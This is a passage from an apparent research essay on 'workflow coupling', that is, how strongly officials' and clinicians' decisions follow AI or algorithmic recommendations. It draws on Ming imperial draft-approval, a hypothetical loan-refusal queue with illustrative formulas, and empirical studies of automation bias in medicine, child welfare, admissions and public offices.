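Rulers who approve papers written by their officials are in a similar position to the clerk. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) uses Chinese imperial history to argue that AI systems that select records and write drafts can take over much of the work of governing while people keep the right to sign. Niu calls the right to decide *auctoritas*, and the capacity to process information and govern *potestas*.

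In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the office of chancellor to hold all executive power himself. The paperwork was too much for one person, so he and his successors came to rely on secretaries, who later became the Grand Secretariat. They read the reports sent to the throne and attached a slip to each with a proposed reply. The emperor could approve the draft in vermilion ink or write a different reply. Niu argues that the draft in effect became the decision, because approving it took a stroke of the brush, while rejecting it meant working through the problem again and writing a new answer. Aghion and Tirole's principal approves because she does not know enough, while Niu's emperor also approves because disagreeing is more work, as it is for the clerk in version (b).

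The reign of a later emperor, Wanli, shows that formal authority and necessity still had some influence. He took the throne in 1572 at age nine, and for ten years the grand secretary Zhang Juzheng effectively led the government without formal authority to issue orders. After Zhang died, Wanli rearranged the administration, and Zhang's followers lost their posts. Later in his reign, Wanli read only a handful of the hundreds of papers that arrived each day. Eunuchs with the red brush handled the rest and mostly confirmed what the secretaries had proposed.

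Yet many appointments could not go ahead without him. He withheld his approval so often that by 1604 more than half of the ministerial and vice-ministerial posts in the empire's two capitals were vacant. He also tried for years to make his third son heir, but many officials supported the eldest, whom he finally appointed in 1601. Because his approval was necessary, he could block decisions, as the clerk can in version (b), but he had less power to choose the outcome.

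The emperor's influence also depended on the form of the draft. Harvard's *Imperial Rescript Draft YZ 4.8.25* (2021), a guide to a document from the Qing dynasty, which followed the Ming, describes how secretaries copied many replies from standard forms in office manuals. Some slips offered the emperor a choice, such as immediate execution or referral to a special tribunal in a criminal case, and some forms had three or four options. A ruler who chooses from such a list has more say than one who confirms a single draft, although the secretaries still decide what goes on the list.

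Niu offers this history as a template for a mechanism, but it is not evidence of how often modern officials follow AI drafts. The paper's statistical analysis addresses a different question. Across ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024, Niu finds that more digitised public services were associated with a lower chance of any AI failure appearing in a public incident database. Niu acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish safer governments from those whose failures go unseen.

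Some of the surviving Qing slips carry changes made by the emperor. A small number of changes would not show that he had little influence, because drafters may write what they expect the ruler to accept. Wanli's eunuchs occasionally departed from the secretaries' proposals because they thought he would disagree, so his views could affect a reply he never read. Aghion and Tirole see the same difficulty in counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, since a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. A scoring model's output is not adjusted to the clerk's views in this way unless the lender trains the model on the clerk's past decisions. If the lender does, the clerk might agree with nearly every score because the model has learned to imitate those decisions.

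## Workflow coupling: definition and measurement

Workflow coupling is the strength of an action's dependence on the model's output. Measuring it requires finding out what would have happened if the output had been different, and a log of past decisions does not contain that information. For example, a clerk whom the model has learned to imitate leaves the same log as a clerk who confirms the model's drafts because rejecting them is more work. Without the model's output, the first clerk would make the same decisions, but the second would make many of them differently.

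### What tightens or loosens coupling

Coupling depends largely on four features of a workflow: what happens by default, how much extra effort it takes to depart from the output, how much time and independent information the reviewer has, and whether anyone can undo the action before it does harm. Researchers have mostly studied these separately.

The default action determines what happens while the clerk is away. In version (c) of the refusal queue, where the clerk has only a veto, refusals go out, while in version (b), where the clerk confirms a pre-filled letter, a backlog builds up. Baum and Laux count the clerk in (b) as part of the process, so their "default run" includes the clerk's click. To see what effect an output has by itself, one has to leave the clerk out too.

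The difference in effort between following a recommendation and departing from it is what matters. If the lender added a second click to both confirming and overriding, the clerk would work more slowly but would have no new reason to prefer either. In version (b), the justification box makes the difference large. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people who receive AI advice. It reports that people weigh the effort of reaching a correct answer against its value to them, and so over-rely on AI less when a mistake could mean sending their boss an unprofessional email than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking reviewers to document a reason whether they agree or disagree. This would narrow the difference in version (b), though a clerk could paste the same sentence under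 every refusal.

A reviewer also needs time to form a view and independent information to base it on. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for using AI to write, defend and test software, measures time pressure as the time available for a decision divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. A clerk who needs fifteen minutes per file and gets five has a ratio of one third. When the ratio is below one, the paper rules out individual approval, so either the system acts within limits that people set beforehand or the action isn't automated. Independent information means evidence other than the system's output, such as bank statements. A clerk who sees only a name and a score has no grounds for disagreeing. The paper's autonomy scale requires people who approve individual actions to form their judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, so it would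 separate version (a) from version (b), which most scales do not.

Reversibility is harder to place because some frameworks, including Singapore's, treat it separately from autonomy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls it the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate, because it "converts an error into a cost". Reversibility loosens coupling only if somebody uses it. Suppose a second clerk rereads each refusal the day after it goes out and phones any applicant the lender should have accepted. If the applicant has lost nothing by then, the second clerk's decision determines the outcome. If nobody rereads the letters, the refusals are just as reversible, but the wrong ones still harm applicants. A measure of coupling can account for this by recording the action as it stands when harm would begin.

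A lender can check all four features before the first application arrives but can't combine them into a single score, because the same justification box may deter one clerk and have no effect on another. Designing a system for human control also doesn't guarantee it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, describes an approval queue that was designed to keep certain decisions in human hands but failed an audit of whether it gave people effective control. The guide recommends deciding before such an audit what observation would count as proof of control.

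### Accuracy, stakes and older uses of the word

Tight coupling can lead to good decisions when the AI is accurate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received AI advice through one of four displays. The share of trials in which they followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the richest. The displays changed how often people followed the advice but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Because the AI was right in 75% of trials, following it more often produced more correct decisions. With a much less accurate system, the same increase in coupling could have made the results worse.

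In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They calculate the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely separately from "discrimination loss", the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Two clerks who each defer to the AI's score in half of all disagreements have the same coupling, but a clerk who chooses those cases carefully makes better decisions than one who tosses a coin.

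Coupling is also distinct from the stakes. A music service that plays whatever its software selects has almost complete coupling but does little harm. A doctor who seldom follows a diagnostic tool may still lose a patient on one of the few occasions when the doctor does follow it. To predict harm, a risk manager needs to know the coupling, how often the outputs are wrong, and how much damage a wrong action does.

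"Coupling" also has other meanings. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled if its parts have little slack between them, so that trouble in one spreads quickly to others, as in a nuclear plant. Version (b) has plenty of slack in this sense, because a letter can wait on the screen for days. Its workflow coupling is still tight if the clerk nearly always ends up confirming letters that go against the clerk's own view of the file. In 1976 the organisation theorist Karl Weick described schools as "loosely coupled" systems, whose parts respond to one another but keep some independence. He was writing about relations within organisations in general, not the link between a particular output and action. Baum and Laux use "coupling" for the tie between person and machine in their "hybrid" cases, such as the surgeon with the augmented-reality display.

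### An illustrative measure

Let $o$ be a yes-or-no output and $a$ the action that follows. In the refusal queue, $o=1$ means that the software recommends refusal, and $a=1$ means that the lender refuses. One way to measure coupling, offered here as an illustration and not as an established standard, is

$$K = P(a=1 \mid do(o=1)) - P(a=1 \mid do(o=0)).$$

$P$ stands for probability. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, and means that an experimenter sets the output instead of leaving it to the model. To estimate $K$, a researcher could attach "refuse" to a random half of a batch of applications and "grant" to the other half, regardless of the real scores, and compare how often the clerks refused in each half. If $K$ is 1, the action always follows the output. If it is 0, the output makes no difference on average, and if it is negative, clerks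 tend to do the opposite of what the software recommends.

Suppose that the output matches the clerk's own judgement in a share $m$ of cases. In the rest, the clerk follows the output anyway in a share $y$, which is the *yield rate*. The agreement rate, meaning the share of cases in which the final action matches the output, is then

$$m + y(1-m).$$

At lender A, the clerk's own judgment usually matches the model's output ($m$ is about 0.956), and the clerk seldom yields to the model when they differ ($y=0.1$). The clerk at lender B often disagrees with the model ($m=0.6$) but nearly always yields to it ($y=0.9$).

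| Per 1,000 applications | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Output matches the clerk's own judgement | 956 | 600 |
| Output differs and the clerk yields | 4 | 360 |
| Output differs and the clerk overrides it | 40 | 40 |
| Agreement rate | 96% | 96% |
| $K$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both logs show 40 overrides. But the software changed about four decisions at lender A and 360 at lender B.

To see why $K$ equals the yield rate here, suppose that lender B's clerk would refuse 30% of applicants without help. If the experimenter sets every output to "refuse", the clerk refuses those 30% and yields on 90% of the other 70%, for a total of 93%. If every output is "grant", the clerk refuses only 10% of the original 30%, or 3% of all applicants. The difference between the two refusal rates is 0.9. At lender A the rates are 37% and 27%, a difference of 0.1. The 30% cancels out, so any other starting figure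 would give the same results.

Past decisions cannot replace the experiment. If the agreement rate is 96% for both kinds of recommendation, each lender refuses 96% of the applicants the model would refuse and 4% of those it would accept. The difference between these refusal rates is 0.92 at both lenders, but at lender A most of it arises because the same facts in the file influence both the clerk and the model.

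In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) use the same structure to model judges who see a risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant. If the judge's own decision differs from the recommendation, the judge follows the recommendation with a certain probability, the yield rate. They point out that this probability is a lower bound on how often judge and tool agree. An agreement rate of 96% is therefore compatible with any yield rate from 0% to 96%.

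The yield rate is what Guo and colleagues call the reliance level, the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from their own. They leave it undefined when the two match. $K$ is still defined in those cases because the experimenter can reverse the output, and it is also defined for a clerk who never forms an independent view.

However, $K$ equals the yield rate only if the clerk yields equally often in every kind of case. An experimenter who reverses outputs at random will sometimes recommend a loan for an applicant with no income and large debts, which the real model would never do. Most clerks would notice, so $K$ could be lower than the yield rate in real disagreements, where the right decision is less obvious.

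The yield rate may also depend on the direction of the recommendation. In version (b) the clerk must justify granting a loan against a low score, but might be free to refuse one despite a high score. Suppose the clerk would refuse 30% of applicants alone, and yields to 90% of unwelcome recommendations to refuse and 20% of unwelcome recommendations to grant. Then $K$ is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2$, or 0.69. For the applicant with the irregular income, whom the clerk would have accepted, the rate is 0.9. A lender that reported only the average would make that applicant's position look better than it is.

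#### When the clerk reviews only some files

The example so far assumes that a person looks at every output. If the clerk reviews only a share $r$ of files, the result depends on what happens to the rest. If the other outputs take effect automatically, as in a veto window, then

$$K = (1-r) + ry.$$

If they lapse, so that nothing happens whatever the output was, then

$$K = ry.$$

With $r=0.3$ and $y=0.5$, $K$ is 0.85 in the veto window and 0.15 where unreviewed outputs lapse. The clerk is equally independent in both workflows, so a study of only the reviewed files would find no difference between them. Even a clerk who never yielded would reduce $K$ only to 0.7 in the veto window, because 70% of the outputs would take effect unread. Where unreviewed outputs lapse, $K$ is lower, but 70% of applicants would never get an answer. Both formulas assume that the clerk chooses which files to open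 without regard to the output. A clerk who opens the doubtful ones first would stop more bad refusals than $K$ suggests.

#### Numerical outputs and assigned weights

For numerical outputs such as a credit limit, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer towards the AI's. If a clerk plans to set a limit of £2,000, the software recommends £3,000 and the clerk settles on £2,400, the weight is 0.4. The result depends on the method of calculation. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the weight on a personal AI's advice was 0.55 when estimated with a statistical fit. The weight of advice from the same experiment was 0.41 after the researchers excluded cases where the advice was close to the person's first forecast and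 limited each ratio to between 0 and 1.

An organisation can also choose a weight in advance. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes combining an AI recommendation with one from an independently validated process, using a weight between 0 and 1 that the organisation adjusts as evidence about the AI changes. This weight is the influence the organisation intends the AI to have, while $K$ estimates the influence it actually has. The two can differ if a clerk edits the combined recommendation.

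### Estimating coupling in a working office

An override log is the easiest evidence to collect because the software can produce it automatically. But as the example of the two lenders shows, it does not reveal what the clerk would have decided alone. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, why they do so and how long they take. It warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, so it also calls for reviews of individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that an organisation should audit a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the output, which an override log leaves out.

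*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. According to the paper, an operator who never overrides a machine that is known to make errors is not reviewing. The comparison needs a long enough record, because a careful operator may have had nothing to correct in a short one. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a run of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing no errors, but in a run of 1,000 that chance is negligible. A lender would also struggle to establish the error rate, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

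Review times can reveal a poor review more easily than they can confirm a good one. A clerk who confirms a forty-page file in two seconds has not read it, but one who spends twenty minutes may be looking for reasons to support the refusal the system proposed. Faster review is not always worse. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and reported more confidence, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A manager could have concluded from the review times that scrutiny had declined, or from the reviewers' confidence that it had improved.

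#### Planting errors

A lender can test its clerks more directly by inserting wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many the clerks reject. Airports have long tested screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 such tests of 728 screeners over four years. A screener's results predicted performance in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. About 100 projected images per screener gave an acceptably consistent score, if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth on average.

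A lender would have trouble testing individual clerks this way because each handles too few files. The airport aimed to put a false threat in 2.9% of bags, a rate at which a person must inspect about 3,450 items to meet 100 planted ones. A clerk who handles twenty files a day would need more than eight months. The lender could pool results from many clerks, but would then learn little about any one of them. The airport system also recorded only hits and misses on planted threats, so it could not show how often screeners raised a false alarm. Similarly, if the lender planted only wrong refusals, a clerk who overturned every refusal would pass.

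Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Edakoth, Howard and Shuggi (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, asked 801 people to check false matches produced by four commercial face recognition algorithms. Reviewers caught some of the errors, but their success varied between algorithms and fell at stricter security settings. The drop is plausible, since a stricter setting should let through only the false matches whose faces look most alike. A test built from one system's obvious mistakes could therefore make reviewers of another system look much better than they are.

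Planting errors can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on them. The share of cancerous cells among the remaining images stayed at 20%. When the researchers raised the share among the known-answer images from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. They were not reviewing AI outputs, and the feedback may have caused much of the effect. Still, a clerk who learns that the office plants many wrong refusals has a reason to distrust the real ones, and the measured coupling would then be lower than it was before the test.

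Any such test needs a way to stop a planted refusal from taking effect if the clerk confirms it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that if a failed test of a gate changes the live system, the test has become an incident. Even a safe test covers only recommendations that are clearly wrong. Competent clerks might disagree about the applicant with the irregular income, and a clerk could catch every planted mistake while still following the score in every case like hers.

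#### Finding out what the clerk would have decided

Recording the clerk's judgement before showing the output gives both $m$ and $y$ directly. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step method. Researchers can then calculate the *switch fraction*, how often people change their first decision after seeing the AI's advice. It would be about 0.4% at lender A and 36% at lender B, whereas the agreement rate does not distinguish the two. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure shows whether the advice was right. They also note that 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants or crowd workers, who may behave differently from people doing their own jobs.

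This method has a more basic flaw for version (b), because requiring a clerk to record a judgement before seeing the score turns the workflow into version (a). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends this requirement as a safeguard, citing earlier research in which it reduced over-reliance. The lender would therefore be measuring an improved workflow and could mistake the result for a description of its usual one.

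A comparison group avoids this. Some clerks see the files with the scores and others see the same files without them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses such a comparison to estimate how often people accept AI advice when a study did not record their first judgement. In simplified form, the calculation is

$$y = \frac{A_{\text{shown}} - A_{\text{hidden}}}{1 - A_{\text{hidden}}},$$

where $A_{\text{shown}}$ and $A_{\text{hidden}}$ are the agreement rates with the output visible and hidden. At lender B this gives $(0.96-0.60)/0.40$, or 0.9. At lender A it is fragile. If the group without scores happened to agree with the model in 95% of cases instead of 95.6%, the estimated yield rate would double to 0.2, and at 96% it would be zero. The more closely the clerks and the model think alike, the more files a lender needs to find out whether the clerks are independent. Treatment of unanimous cases matters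 too. *Beyond AI advice* counts the acceptance rate as zero where everyone in the comparison group already agreed with the AI, while Guo and colleagues would leave such cases out. Counting them as zero lowers the average even though they contain no evidence about yielding.

The lender has to keep the model running and store its recommendations unseen to know what the hidden output would have been. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) calls this silent deployment and sorts decisions into four classes. An "always aligned" decision matches the recommendation whether or not the person sees it, and a "never aligned" one matches in neither case. A "yielding" decision matches only if the person sees the recommendation, and a "contrarian" one matches only if the person does not. The agreement rate when people see the recommendation,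 minus the rate when they do not, equals the share of yielding decisions minus the share of contrarian ones. Any clerks who defy the software on principle would therefore hide some of the yielding by others, so Wang and Baiocchi have to assume that there are no contrarian decisions when they estimate effects on the yielding group.

Hiding outputs is easier to justify than reversing them, because no applicant faces a deliberately false recommendation. But showing scores for only some of a clerk's files may affect how the clerk treats all of them. Raji and Liu discuss an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a single judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to be consistent might ignore the scores, then follow them closely once every case has one. Raji and Liu model this possibility and two others. Judges may respond less to the tool as it labels more defendants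 high-risk, or as they see it make more mistakes. If any of these models holds, the yield rate in a trial depends partly on how the researchers set up the trial.

Coupling may also change over time. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish among a person's first response to an algorithm's output, their response after long use, and their unaided decisions after the tool is taken away. They propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different dates. Of the 274 trials they reviewed, 206 took place in a laboratory or used invented cases, and only 51 examined whether the effect of assistance changed with repeated use or persisted after it ended. A lender that hides the scores for a week after years of use may find that the clerks' decisions still largely match the model's, because the clerks have learned its patterns. The calculation would then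 treat those decisions as the clerks' own, even though the model had shaped them, and would understate the coupling.

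## What human reviewers change in practice

Few researchers have set out to measure how often reviewers yield to an algorithm. Most report an agreement rate, which is how often people followed its recommendations, or how accurate people were with and without it. Their results also conflict. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI tools for clinicians in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that the tools improve decisions in some cases but not others, and that it is not always clear why.

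The main worry is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The definition used in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, covers two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, as when a clerk in the refusal queue confirms an unfounded refusal. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a clerk grants a hopeless loan because the score was high.

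### Clinicians given wrong advice

Medicine has the cleanest experiments, because researchers can often establish the right answer. In a 2023 laboratory experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals checked 200 knee MRI scans for a ruptured ligament. Each clinician read every scan twice, at least 14 days apart, once with an AI diagnosis on the screen and once without. Average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. Clinicians made 290 mistakes with the AI. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the same clinician gave the right answer without it. The researchers attributed these 132 mistakes to automation bias.

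The 45.5% is a share of the remaining mistakes, not an agreement rate or a yield rate, so it would rise if the AI prevented more of the other mistakes, even if it misled no one else. Because the study pairs each assisted reading with an unassisted one, the published figures allow a rough estimate of how often clinicians yielded to the AI. When the AI was wrong, clinicians switched to a wrong answer in about 24% of the cases they had read correctly alone. When the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in about 97% of the cases they had misread alone. Some of these switches would have happened anyway, because people sometimes read the same scan differently the second time.

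These clinicians therefore yielded far more readily to good advice than to bad. The AI was right on about 91% of the scans. The clinicians who used it were right more often, and they reached the right answer in about two thirds of the readings where it was wrong. But they judged its influence poorly. The researchers interviewed 20 of them, and all denied that the AI had misled them.

An older experiment found much stronger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the figures were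 82.3% and 45.5%. This comparison is closer to the coupling measure $K$ than to an agreement rate, though it would match $K$ only if the two sets of mammograms were equally hard.

Since then, researchers have repeated the test with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The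 physicians given flawed recommendations made the right first-choice diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

If the whole gap in first-choice diagnoses came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 62%, or 29 points lower than in the other group. The effect was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. But the trial does not give a yield rate, because the researchers did not record what each physician would have diagnosed alone, and the comparison group had correct advice instead of none. Part of the gap may therefore come from lacking correct advice.

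#### From written cases to clinics

Results from real consultations are less alarming. Two studies followed clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma, at 16 clinics run by the Kenyan company Penda Health. The earlier study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), examined records from 2024, when officers could press a button to get a language model's comments on their notes. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found that in 62% of them the officer had changed nothing in response to the comments.

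The panel considered 115 of the model's responses potentially harmful. Officers appeared to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48. Officers usually did not change their notes, but they appeared to follow more than half of the potentially harmful advice at least in part. The panel inferred this from the records, and some officers may already have been planning the same treatment. Follow-up found no patients who came to harm as a result.

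In a later version of the tool, the comments appeared automatically, with a red alert for serious concerns. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this version with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

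These figures come close to a yield rate, because an alert appeared only when the model flagged something the officer had already written. The rate is about 20% if only full adherence counts and about 77% if partial adherence counts too. The workflow also favoured the officer's own plan, which went ahead unless the officer changed it, and ignoring an alert carried no penalty.

Yet loose coupling can come from ignoring good advice as well as from thinking carefully. The experts considered the officer's response to the alert unjustified in 71.6% of cases. About 2% of patients in each arm had a treatment failure within 14 days, with no statistically significant difference between the arms.

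*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another randomised trial in real clinics, where some physicians received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these physicians' notes from those written without the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The analysis looked for systematic differences between groups, so it could have missed a few physicians copying a wrong assessment.

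### Overrides in public offices

Evidence from public authorities more often consists of override counts than experiments. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than 1% of cases, according to the digital rights group Panoptykon. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

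An agreement rate above 99% suggests rubber-stamping but does not prove it, because nobody recorded which profile the clerks would have chosen without the computer. For the same reason, 40 overrides could not distinguish lender A from lender B. The clerks corrected fewer than 1% of the profiles, so any errors in the rest took effect.

The design of an office's software can also suggest where reviewers are likely to yield to its recommendations. The campaign group Privacy International reported in 2024 that the UK Home Office's tool for prioritising immigration cases required officials to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one, as in version (b) of the refusal queue. Rejecting a recommendation therefore took more work than accepting one, but this does not show how many officials the extra work deterred.

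When officials override a tool, they may make its decisions worse. Under a bail reform in Kentucky, each risk score came with a default recommendation that judges could override. Albright found that judges overrode the default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones (recounted in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. A high override rate can therefore reflect bias or poor judgement about when to step in, as well as careful review.

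### Call screeners who discounted a faulty score

The best-known evidence that reviewers matter comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report of abuse or neglect, meaning to have it investigated. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score for each report, from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. If the score for a child's predicted risk of being removed from home was 18 or higher, the software labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

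The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some of its inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones shown to workers. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

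Workers screened in 66% of the calls that the software labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The fault also made some scores too low, and workers handled those errors better. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. For calls that should have had the mandatory label, the screen-in rate was about the same however low the displayed score was.

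The 66% is an agreement rate, and the drop to 57% shows that workers were responding to something other than the label, but neither figure measures what they would have done without the label. Before the tool was introduced, workers screened in 58% of the calls that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they screened in 71%. Using the earlier period as a comparison group gives a rough yield rate of $(0.71-0.58)/(1-0.58)$, or about 31%. This assumes that nothing else changed. The fault also kept the label off some of these calls, so the yield rate for calls that carried it could be different.

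De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the study was retrospective. The fault was not a randomised experiment, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The recalculated score is a better prediction, but it can still be wrong about a family. The outcomes of the investigations nevertheless support the workers' judgement. Among screened-in calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, and for 15% of the others.

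### Later field experiments

Newer studies are randomised, unlike the Allegheny analysis. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a trial with 4,681 cases in which some child-protection workers had access to an algorithm when deciding what to investigate. Workers with access shifted investigations towards children at greater risk, but did not follow the algorithm's predictions mechanically. Hospital admissions related to maltreatment fell. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than full automation. The trial measures the effect of giving workers the tool, which is different from the effect of reversing its output.

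The admissions experiment by Lee, Alvero and colleagues comes closer to doing that. The researchers built two prediction models of similar accuracy for a selective US university and randomly chose which model's score officers saw, because deliberately showing them a false score would have harmed applicants. The score ran from 1 to 10 and predicted the chance of admission. The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 cycle, and for those applicants chance decided whether officers saw the higher or the lower score.

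When the two models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Applicants with higher displayed scores were still much more likely to get in, because the officers and the models were judging the same applications and mostly agreed, as at lender A.

The researchers' *algorithmic sensitivity* is the same kind of quantity as $K$, except that they changed the score by about two points on average instead of reversing it. A small effect is also hard to detect when few applicants get in. About 4% of applicants in the disagreement group got in when officers saw the lower score, and the margin of error allows for an increase of about one percentage point, which would be a quarter more admissions. The university used the score to direct officers' attention and never rejected anyone because of it. A lender whose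 software drafts a refusal for every low score could see a much larger effect.

Human discretion also mattered at Georgia State University, where advisers used an algorithm to find students who might need help. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes the advisers' judgement as connecting risk scores to effective help. Lee, Alvero and colleagues report an estimate that the programme's advisers plausibly chose about two thirds of their interventions using information the algorithm did not have. They also cite a randomised trial in which showing judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions.

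### Why some reviewers yield less

These studies differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause. Most of the evidence of harm comes from studies in which researchers planted errors in medical cases, while most of the reassuring evidence comes from officials doing their normal jobs. The tasks differ too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias has concentrated on diagnosis, where a right answer exists and people could in principle find it. The opposite of automation bias, *algorithm aversion*, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, appears mainly in studies of predictions. A child-welfare score is a prediction, so the call workers may have resisted it partly because nobody could show them that it was right.

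The workers most plausibly succeeded because they had information independent of the tool. They could hear the caller's account and look up the county's records themselves, so they could still get the correct data when the score was wrong. They had also made these decisions for years without the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether later recruits would do as well. Admissions officers also had independent information, since they read recommendation letters that the models never received.

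Reviewers need the expertise to interpret the information as well as access to it. Every clinician in the knee experiment saw the scan itself, but those without training in sports medicine were the most susceptible to the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. Explanations from the software do not reliably make up for a lack of expertise. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a 2023 experiment led by Sarah Jabbour found that biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and by about nine even when the AI explained its predictions.

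Time and workload have a less consistent effect. With the AI's help, the clinicians without sports-medicine training cut their average reading time from 16 seconds to 9, which left less time to notice a mistake. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review also links time pressure to over-reliance. But the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still did worse with flawed advice. The admissions officers faced a growing number of applications, yet they hardly responded to the score. Extra time may help only if reviewers spend it checking. In *Check the box!*, a study of software that shortlists job applicants, how closely people verified the output affected the quality of their decisions.

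An organisation can more easily change how much harder it is to disagree with a recommendation than to agree, but none of these studies isolates the effect of that difference. Allegheny's rule made only one kind of disagreement harder, and workers still screened out 34% of the calls labelled mandatory. The physicians in Pakistan faced no such added difficulty, yet the errors affected them. Reviewers can therefore yield without the added difficulty, and they don't always yield when it is present. It probably makes reviewers who are already unsure more likely to yield. A fair test would compare two offices that differ only in this respect.

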